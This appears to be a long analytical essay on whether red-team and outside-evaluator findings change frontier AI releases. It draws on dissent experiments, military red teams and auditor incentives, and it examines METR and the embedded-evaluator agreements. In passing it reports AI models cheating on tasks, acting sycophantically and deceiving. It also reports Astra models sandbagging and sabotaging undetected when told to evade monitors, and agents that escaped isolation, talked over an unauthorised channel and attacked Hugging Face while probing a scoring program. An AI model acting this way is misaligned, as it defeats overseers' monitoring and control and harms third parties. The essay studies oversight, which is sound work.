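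Anthropic has even delayed a model without a finding. After its stock market debut in November 2026, it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Dario Amodei's statement that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted this. The company wanted time to meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models but had kept releasing models in recent months, so even the extent of the delay is uncertain. By Amodei's account, the delay should not be credited to red-teaming.

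The public cases could be very misleading. In an invented example, two companies each make 40 serious findings over two years, and each discloses four.

| | Strict company | Lax company |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a release, disclosed | 3 | 3 |
| Changed a release, not disclosed | 33 | 3 |
| Did not change a release, disclosed | 1 | 1 |
| Did not change a release, not disclosed | 3 | 33 |
| Share of disclosed findings that changed a release | 75% | 75% |
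| Share of all findings that changed a release | 90% | 15% |

The two companies look identical to outsiders because the strict one did not disclose 33 repairs, which were dull, and the lax one did not disclose 33 releases, which were embarrassing. Each also admitted to one mistake, perhaps because the public had already noticed it. A third company might look the same if its testing was so weak that it made only four findings, and it acted on three of them.

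### What the cases share

A few examples can suggest what to look for, though they cannot show how often findings change a release. The table compares them on three points that might explain why a finding had an effect.

| Case | Who made the finding | Limit set beforehand | Public pressure before the decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | METR | None for cheating on tasks | Little | Released; no known change |
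| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's expert testers | None for sycophancy | Little | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo, and Anthropic's own staff | None published for deception | None about the finding, which was private | Further training, then release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Partly, as OpenAI required adequate safeguards | Some | Reported repair, then release |
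| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's staff | Yes, "Critical" hacking ability | Strong | Delay, new safeguards and restricted access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's staff | Behaviour could block a launch, but with no published pass mark | Very strong | Not released |

The two largest changes followed findings by OpenAI's own staff, while outsiders' findings led at most to repairs. This does not show that insiders are better critics, since they also test for longer, see more versions and can raise a problem before the company has committed to a release date. The expert testers whose findings had no effect in April 2025 were also insiders.

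Astra offers a better comparison for limits set in advance, because OpenAI had to respond to two kinds of worrying evidence about the same model. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking ability, and it changed its plans substantially when it thought Astra might cross it. The company did much less when it found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI promised to investigate further and released the model. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, and OpenAI released that model too.

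The comparison is suggestive, though the two findings differed in more than the threshold. OpenAI had seen the evasion mostly when it asked the model for it, and Astra kept to its restrictions better than Sol did. An outside criminal with a powerful hacking tool may also have seemed the more pressing danger. Thresholds also leave much to judgement. In April 2026, according to Transformer, GPT-5.5 seemed almost as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

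Public pressure is the hardest of the three to separate from the others. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 a day before AI executives were due at the White House, and days after it had paused training over another incident involving a different model. Releasing a model that had scored as more deceptive in OpenAI's own tests would have been very hard to defend that week. In a quieter year, OpenAI might have released it and reported the same results in a footnote.

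Pressure evidently does not force a company to slow down, however. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, under much the same scrutiny as OpenAI, had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public, which can make a delay look either responsible or expensive. Companies also sometimes act without pressure, as when Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4 while almost nobody outside the company knew of the problem. But the model had not yet launched, and the retraining also improved the product. None of the public cases shows a company stopping a release over a finding that was private, expensive to act on and not covered by a written limit. Companies would also be least likely to publicise this kind of finding if they went ahead with the release.

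### Records that would settle the question

A company could do much to show whether findings change what it releases by starting a log before testing begins. For each planned release, staff would record the intended date, version and safeguards. Testers would enter every serious finding with a severity rating before anyone decided what to do about it. Managers would add their decision and the reason, and testers would later record whether the fault remained in the version customers received. Fixes made without publicity would then count in the company's favour, and findings that managers dismissed would stay in the total.

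Most of the log could stay private. The company might publish only the number of findings at each level of severity and what became of them, while an embedded evaluator checked a random sample of entries against the testers' notes. The evaluator would also need the messages in which managers discussed a delay, because the official reason may be the most flattering of several. The log would still omit whatever the testers failed to find, so somebody would have to compare it with the problems each model caused after release.

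Outside testers could keep a smaller log. The UK institute tests models from more than one developer, and could report how each one responded to findings that the institute rated equally serious, as long as no developer could veto the log. In the most recent case, it would help just to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each concealed an obstacle on the same test.

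## Whether assigned critics work as well as sincere ones

The experts who felt that something was off about GPT-4o in April 2025 were doing a job OpenAI had given them. A manager who expects testers to object may give their objections little weight, even if the testers believe them. People voice assigned dissent because it is their role, and sincere dissent because they believe it. A company that pays a red team to look for problems will always get some assigned dissent. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments, and governments tried both long before AI companies did.

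### Devil's advocates and no critic at all

Much of the early research came from business schools and tested whether an assigned critic was better than none. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave groups of MBA students a business case to decide in one of three ways. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. In devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up a plan, the other half attacked it, and they revised it until both halves could accept it. In dialectical inquiry groups, the second half instead proposed a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debated.

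Both methods that required argument produced better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups that had to argue produced significantly better recommendations than their own members' average, while consensus groups did not. Argument apparently helped groups use what their members already knew.

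Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier studies found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. It is less clear whether devil's advocacy works better than dialectical inquiry. The 1986 experiment found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions, but *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found the reverse in 25 groups working on a planning task. The devil's advocacy groups in that study also took longer.

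These results support red-teaming to some extent. A company with no organised criticism would probably make better decisions if it appointed a critic, though its staff might be less satisfied with their meetings.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Assigned critics do worse than people who really disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer and had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier testing that they would prefer a low award.

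The messages that seemed to come from other participants had been written in advance. Some participants met no disagreement. Others read arguments for a high award from someone who seemed to believe them, and a third group read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

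Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. In one version the group did not know what the advocate really thought, in another they knew she privately agreed with the majority, and in the third they knew she believed what she was arguing. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same comments in every condition. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led them to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. The version of the devil's advocate they faced made no difference.

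In Nemeth's experiment, one devil's advocate believed her own arguments and differed from the sincere dissenter only because someone had asked her to make them. That was enough to remove the benefit of sincere dissent. This condition matters most for AI companies, because many red-teamers do worry about the models they test.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, got a similar result with 201 employees and managers from various organisations. They asked people individually which option they preferred, then put them into groups of three in which either all members had chosen the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also had to use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to reduce groups' tendency to look for information that supports the option they already favour. This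 was partly because disagreement lowered confidence, and people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to check it.

Sincere dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem that they could solve only by combining what each member knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it, while groups that began with different preferences did better, even if all of those preferences were wrong.

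Assigned critics helped the MBA students but not Nemeth's participants. One likely reason is that Nemeth's advocates typed from a script, while the students had to find real faults in a plan that their colleagues then had to revise. A working red team is more like the students. The researchers also measured different things, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model is safe more than it needs a long list of creative solutions.

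Companies can use both kinds of critic together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) tested whether groups dividing money between two options over several rounds would keep backing a losing one. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did so less. This suggests that an assigned critic may work best among colleagues who already disagree, perhaps because the role gives them permission to say so.

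The evidence has clear limits. Most of the experiments had students make a single decision with strangers. Exceptions include the two German studies with employees or repeated decisions, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), which followed middle managers over time. There seems to be no large direct replication of Nemeth's experiments. None of this research covers a situation like that of a red team that examines 20 models over five years, while managers learn how often its warnings are right.

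### Why people discount a critic who plays a part

Nemeth's explanation is that people treat an argument with a role-player as a kind of game. They have little reason to engage with her because they cannot change the mind of someone who is pretending. She also has not shown the courage of risking unpopularity for a belief. The role also affects the critic. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for things they do not believe. Assigned critics can therefore raise superficial objections, and their colleagues may still come to dislike them.

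Managers also have a more rational reason to discount some critics. If a critic objects to almost every model, the fact that she objects is almost no evidence of a fault. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious hidden fault. A critic whose job is to object does so for 19 of those 20, but also for 72 of the 80 sound ones. When she objects, the chance of a serious fault is 19 in 91, or about 21%, compared with 20% before she spoke. A more selective critic objects to 14 of the faulty models and 8 of the sound ones. She misses more faults, but when she objects the chance is 14 in 22, or about 64%. Managers should still listen to the first critic's reasons for objecting.

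This cannot explain all of Nemeth's results, because participants discounted the devil's advocate even when they knew that she believed what she said. But it suggests how a red team could earn more attention than a devil's advocate, who has to object every time. A red team can report that it attacked a model for two weeks and found nothing important, and people will then take its later warnings more seriously.

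Effort may also make assigned criticism more convincing. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm where staff who have decided to buy a stock spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. She compares this to a clone of sincere dissent. An AI company could ask the team that wants to launch a model to write such a memo before reading the red team's report.

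### When the critic is a machine

Companies increasingly assign the critic's role to software, which has no convictions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem with a correct answer that no member could work out alone. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate was 32.6% without help and 56.5% with a language model in the chat. The model argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too fast, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the devil's advocacy. The groups could also check any challenge against the facts in front of them. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether such help would work where no correct answer exists.

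Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results when group members differed in rank. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, they put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and steered the junior towards a different choice. In one condition, the junior could send objections privately to an AI system, which reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with objections it had generated itself. This was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe than they did without the system, with an average score of 3.17 compared with 4.25. Several said the group had overlooked their views. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the whole experiment, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

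The juniors' dissent was sincere, but it reached the seniors in a form that looked assigned. Something similar could happen at an AI company that merges testers' worries into an automated report. A manager who would have taken a call from an alarmed colleague may skim the same concern in a long list on a dashboard. However, the seniors were only playing a role, and real executives might have read more carefully.

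### George Ball and the war in Vietnam

An organisation can also turn a sincere dissenter into an assigned one. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist, worked in the State Department and the White House under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) he tried to explain how able and well-meaning officials had led the United States deeper into the war. One reason he gave was that the government had "domesticated" its dissenters.

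His main example was George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, who opposed the escalation. Colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, asked him from time to time to present his case, and listened politely. By Thomson's account, Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, the others could feel they had given the opposing view a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Ball recalled in his memoirs that Johnson also found the label of devil's advocate useful because it gave outsiders an innocent explanation if they heard a senior official opposed the war.

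This differs from co-optation as Selznick described it, because Ball already held high office and did not need to be brought in. He was much closer to Nemeth's third devil's advocate, who believed what she was arguing.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over the next, and so never found the right moment to use that influence. A red-teamer may similarly decide not to fight over a moderate flaw because she wants managers to take her seriously later.

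Thomson's account has the weaknesses of any insider's. He opposed the war himself, and he could not know what Johnson would have done if Ball had resigned in public protest in 1965. He conceded that things might have got worse faster without Ball. Johnson may also have listened carefully and rejected Ball's advice for other reasons, such as fear of looking weak. But it is easy to imagine the same danger at a company that gives its head of red-teaming ten minutes in every launch meeting, where her colleagues expect her to be worried, thank her, and move on to the next item.

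### Red teams in the armed forces and intelligence agencies

The armed forces have the longest experience of permanent red teams. A panel of advisers to the Pentagon reviewed them in the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The panel defined red teams broadly enough to include devil's advocates as well as people who play the enemy. It judged the Pentagon's use of them mixed at best, but still wanted more of them. According to Inside Defense, a trade publication, one aim was to avoid the complacency that often follows success.

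The board listed several ways red teams fail. A team may not take its work seriously, or the bureaucracy it is supposed to challenge may capture it. It may work so far from decision-makers that nobody needs to respond. If it has too little contact with the planners, they may see it as one more critic on the sidelines. It may also leak its findings and lose the trust of the leaders it advises. Avoiding one of these failures can make another more likely. A team that works closely with planners will understand their plans but be easier to capture, and if it never discusses its findings outside, it will keep its leaders' trust but give them less reason to act.

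Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) draws lessons from cases in the armed forces, intelligence agencies and business. Zenko argues that the boss must want the criticism, that the team should be independent but know the organisation well, and that organisations should red-team neither too rarely nor too often. He chose his cases for what they could teach, so they cannot show how often red teams succeed.

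One of the best-known examples is Millennium Challenge, a huge American war game held in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and put tighter limits on what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. The organisers had some reason to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other things, and they disputed whether his attack was realistic. But their changes made the American side much more likely to win.

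Before September 2001, a red team at the Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly got mock weapons and explosives past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, later said that the agency did little about the results. Officials could see that the screeners had missed a weapon without having to trust his opinion, but the team apparently lacked an official who would act on what it found.

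Red teams can help more when leaders have asked a question and are still undecided. In 2011, American intelligence agencies had several groups reassess the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Some estimates of the probability that he was there were as low as 40%. President Obama went ahead with the raid, but he knew how uncertain the evidence was and could plan for being wrong.

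Making a unit permanent guarantees neither its survival nor its success. The Army opened its red-team school at Fort Leavenworth in 2004 and closed it in 2021, at a time of budget cuts. Such a school is an easy target for savings because its best results are the mistakes it prevents, which are hard to see. The Israeli intelligence unit set up after 1973 to challenge prevailing assumptions still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised the country.

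### Demonstrated faults and contested judgements

AI red teams can demonstrate the faults they report, which George Ball could not do. When OpenAI's experts had Astra break into a web browser, managers did not need to wonder whether the experts were sincere, because they could ask someone else to repeat the attack. Participants in the dissent experiments judged questions such as how much compensation an injured person deserved, so it was natural for them to consider who was arguing and why. People probably discount an assigned critic much less when she can show them the fault, although nobody seems to have tested this at AI companies.

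However, a demonstration usually settles less than it seems to. Suppose a red-teamer gets a model to explain how to disable the alarms at a water-treatment plant. Her manager can repeat her 40 messages and get the same answer, but he may still argue that the information is in a textbook, that few criminals would have the patience to send 40 messages, and that a filter will probably catch them. She disagrees with all of this but cannot prove him wrong by running the attack again, so it matters whether he thinks she calls everything severe.

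Simulations must also be judged for realism. Van Riper's critics could say that real boats would not have done what his did. An AI company can similarly say that a model attacked a system only because it had identified the system as fake. Testers may be unable to rule this out, as Anthropic found with its own simulations.

When a company sets a limit in advance, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, managers need to rely less on the tester's judgement, because she only has to show that the model has crossed that limit.

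Trust matters most when the criticism is that a company should not build something at all. A red-teamer cannot demonstrate that a more persuasive chatbot would be bad for elections in ten years' time, and her job probably doesn't include saying so. If she says it anyway, she is speaking as a sincere dissenter, but her managers may assume she is only playing her assigned role. For decisions like this, a company would do better to copy the way Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed their groups. It could ask reviewers privately, before any discussion, whether they would go ahead, and then include some who would not on the panel. It would first need to employ such people, and they would have to believe that a candid answer was safe.

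## Whether dependence on access and money softens outside evaluators

A developer cannot fire an outside evaluator, but it can decline to invite one back. Evaluators' reports alone rarely show whether this affects what they write, because a report can be mild either because the model is safe or because the evaluator is worried about not being invited back. Telling these apart requires knowing what a completely honest report on the same model would contain. Nobody can make that comparison for AI, but four economists could make it for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their trial is the best causal evidence on how the terms on which examiners work affect their honesty.

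### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visit each plant three times a year and measure what comes out of its pipes and chimneys. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The formal safeguards require auditors to renew their certificates every two years and bar them from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors can also lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

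Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system nevertheless produced very unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

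Working with the regulator, the economists randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system for two years. Under this system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

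Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution where the new terms applied, so the improvement came from the terms rather than from better auditors.

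The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate by between a third and a half. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over a limit, but it ordered a disconnection or warned of closure in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

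Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison was over time, not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other, because an auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the money without reporting more accurately, and one who faces checks but still needs plants to hire her can profit from a reputation for leniency.

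### Bias without dishonesty

AI evaluators seem more likely to skew a judgement without noticing than to knowingly invent a result, and experiments on accountants suggest how easily this happens. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described two of them in a 2002 article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. In one, participants estimated the value of a fictional company from identical information, some as the buyer's auditor and others as the seller's. The seller's auditors gave higher values, even when the researchers asked for their private opinion and offered a reward for accuracy.

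In the other experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company itself had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. They had no real client or future business to protect, so imagining the relationship was enough to change their judgement. The experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in a real audit, where colleagues and lawyers check the work.

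Duflo and colleagues cite this line of research, which suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. Their own results are more hopeful, since better incentives made auditors much more truthful. But the Gujarat auditors measured chemicals by a standard procedure, whereas an AI evaluator may have to judge whether three suspicious records out of 10,000 are isolated oddities or a worrying pattern, and an honest person could choose either description.

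### When softening pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a model and can either report it bluntly or call it moderate. A blunt report raises the chance that the developer will end the relationship by 25 percentage points. The relationship is worth $4 million to the evaluator, made up of $1 million in fees and $3 million in access that it could not get elsewhere. If it softens the report, there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out, which would cost it $6 million in lost grants and credibility. An evaluator that considered only its own interests would soften the report whenever

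extra chance of losing the relationship × value of the relationship > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

The table applies this rule to the invented figures and then changes the terms.

| Terms | Expected cost of a blunt report | Expected cost of a softened report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee and access both at risk | 25% × $4m = $1m | 10% × $6m = $0.6m | Soften |
| No fee from the developer | 25% × $3m = $0.75m | 10% × $6m = $0.6m | Soften |
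| No fee, and checks that double the chance of exposure | 25% × $3m = $0.75m | 20% × $6m = $1.2m | Report bluntly |
| No fee, and a developer that can rarely end access | 5% × $3m = $0.15m | 10% × $6m = $0.6m | Report bluntly |

Giving up the fee does not change the evaluator's choice here, because access makes up most of what it could lose. If access were worth only $2 million, giving up the fee would make the blunt report the cheaper choice.

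The calculation leaves out honesty, which probably matters a great deal to people who choose this work. Yet even a conscientious evaluator can fall into Thomson's effectiveness trap if she fears that nobody will examine the next model if the developer ends her access.

### METR's terms

METR forgoes fees but still needs access to developers' models. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have provided it with models and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would therefore lose support for its other work as well as the chance to write a report.

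METR also says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but some critics still doubt its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, among those who point to METR's ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR's critics do not all fear the same bias. Such ties could make it lenient towards people it knows, but funders and colleagues who worry about AI could also make it too quick to see danger.

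METR's control over publication has varied between exercises. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and disclosed private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

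METR designed the exercise to assess companies instead of particular models, and to repeat it periodically. This makes it easier for evaluators to be candid, because the reviews are not tied to a launch date. A fault reported a week before a launch could cause an expensive delay. Assessing four companies together may also make each less willing to be the one that withdraws.

OpenAI had more formal power over the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before publication. METR says both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation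 as "robust formal oversight", though it defended the review as reasonable and called the exercise an excellent step forward.

This candour is useful, but METR's staff knew about the veto while writing, as they did when they reviewed Anthropic's risk report. If they chose milder words from the start, later edits would not show it. The same problem applies to METR's September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

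### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal model with some safeguards lowered. Agents running on the model escaped from their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over several days. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 1* that the model was loose for a week before OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI has since shut the model down permanently.

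OpenAI then allowed a limited inquiry, in which two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research initially had two days on site. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

METR published the findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Mowshowitz and others had initially written that the model broke in to get the answers to its test.

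Three people could not have read all this material in six days. Even reading eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in their report that these agents are less reliable than human researchers and have much worse judgement. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. One of the investigators admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI systems are doing when they work together.

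The investigators were willing to criticise OpenAI, and they described hundreds of its agents joining an attack on another company. But their independence did not give them more time. If the records contained a subtle sign of something worse, a faulty AI summary could have hidden it from all three investigators, even though they were willing to report it.

### Deeper access and fewer details

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals.

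OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The two outside evaluators had agreed to this and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future. Readers can learn from the summary that the evaluators found serious vulnerabilities, but they cannot judge how much it leaves out.

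METR got better terms from Anthropic for a longer investigation, between 12 August and 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, includes METR's note on redactions in German. Anthropic could redact any private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

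METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

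An evaluator afraid of losing access might have avoided such a finding, so this is some evidence against softening. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had itself been saying that AI was speeding up its work, and investors may welcome that news even if regulators do not. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, explaining that the material could help other developers. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

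### The embedded agreements

The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are meant to see more over a longer period. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture that month, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train.

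The table compares the announced terms. A dash marks a term that the accounts cited here do not give.

| Evaluator and host | Who pays | Access | Choice of questions | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, at OpenAI | – | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold items for technical, security or commercial reasons | Four agreed claims about subversion | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to come out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
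| METR, at OpenAI | METR takes no payment | Samples of checkpoints and records from one training run | METR, within that run and the agreed access | – | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | – | Approved models and safety documents | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved researchers | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
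| Goodfire, at OpenAI | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Monitoring and debugging of training | – | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Direct conversations with employees | No settled standard for reporting |

Accenture has been promised the broadest access and has the clearest financial tie to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will be able to observe models during training and follow the decisions that govern them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic believes the money should eventually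 come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture's size gives it some protection against financial dependence on Anthropic. Accenture reported 2025 revenue of about $70 billion in a press release about the partnership. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would be less than 0.3% of that revenue. The agreement is also non-exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers. But the managers who run the evaluation or the joint business group may depend on Anthropic far more than the parent company does.

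IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion earlier in the year. Goodfire's managers decided that the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Refusing a large offer suggests some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers because it hopes to sell them tools. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looked much like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

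### Objections and replies

Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and several researchers complained that the November agreements offered much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assignments were narrow. She also objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, arguing that these conversations help evaluators find their own blind spots. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack channels, where staff discuss their work.

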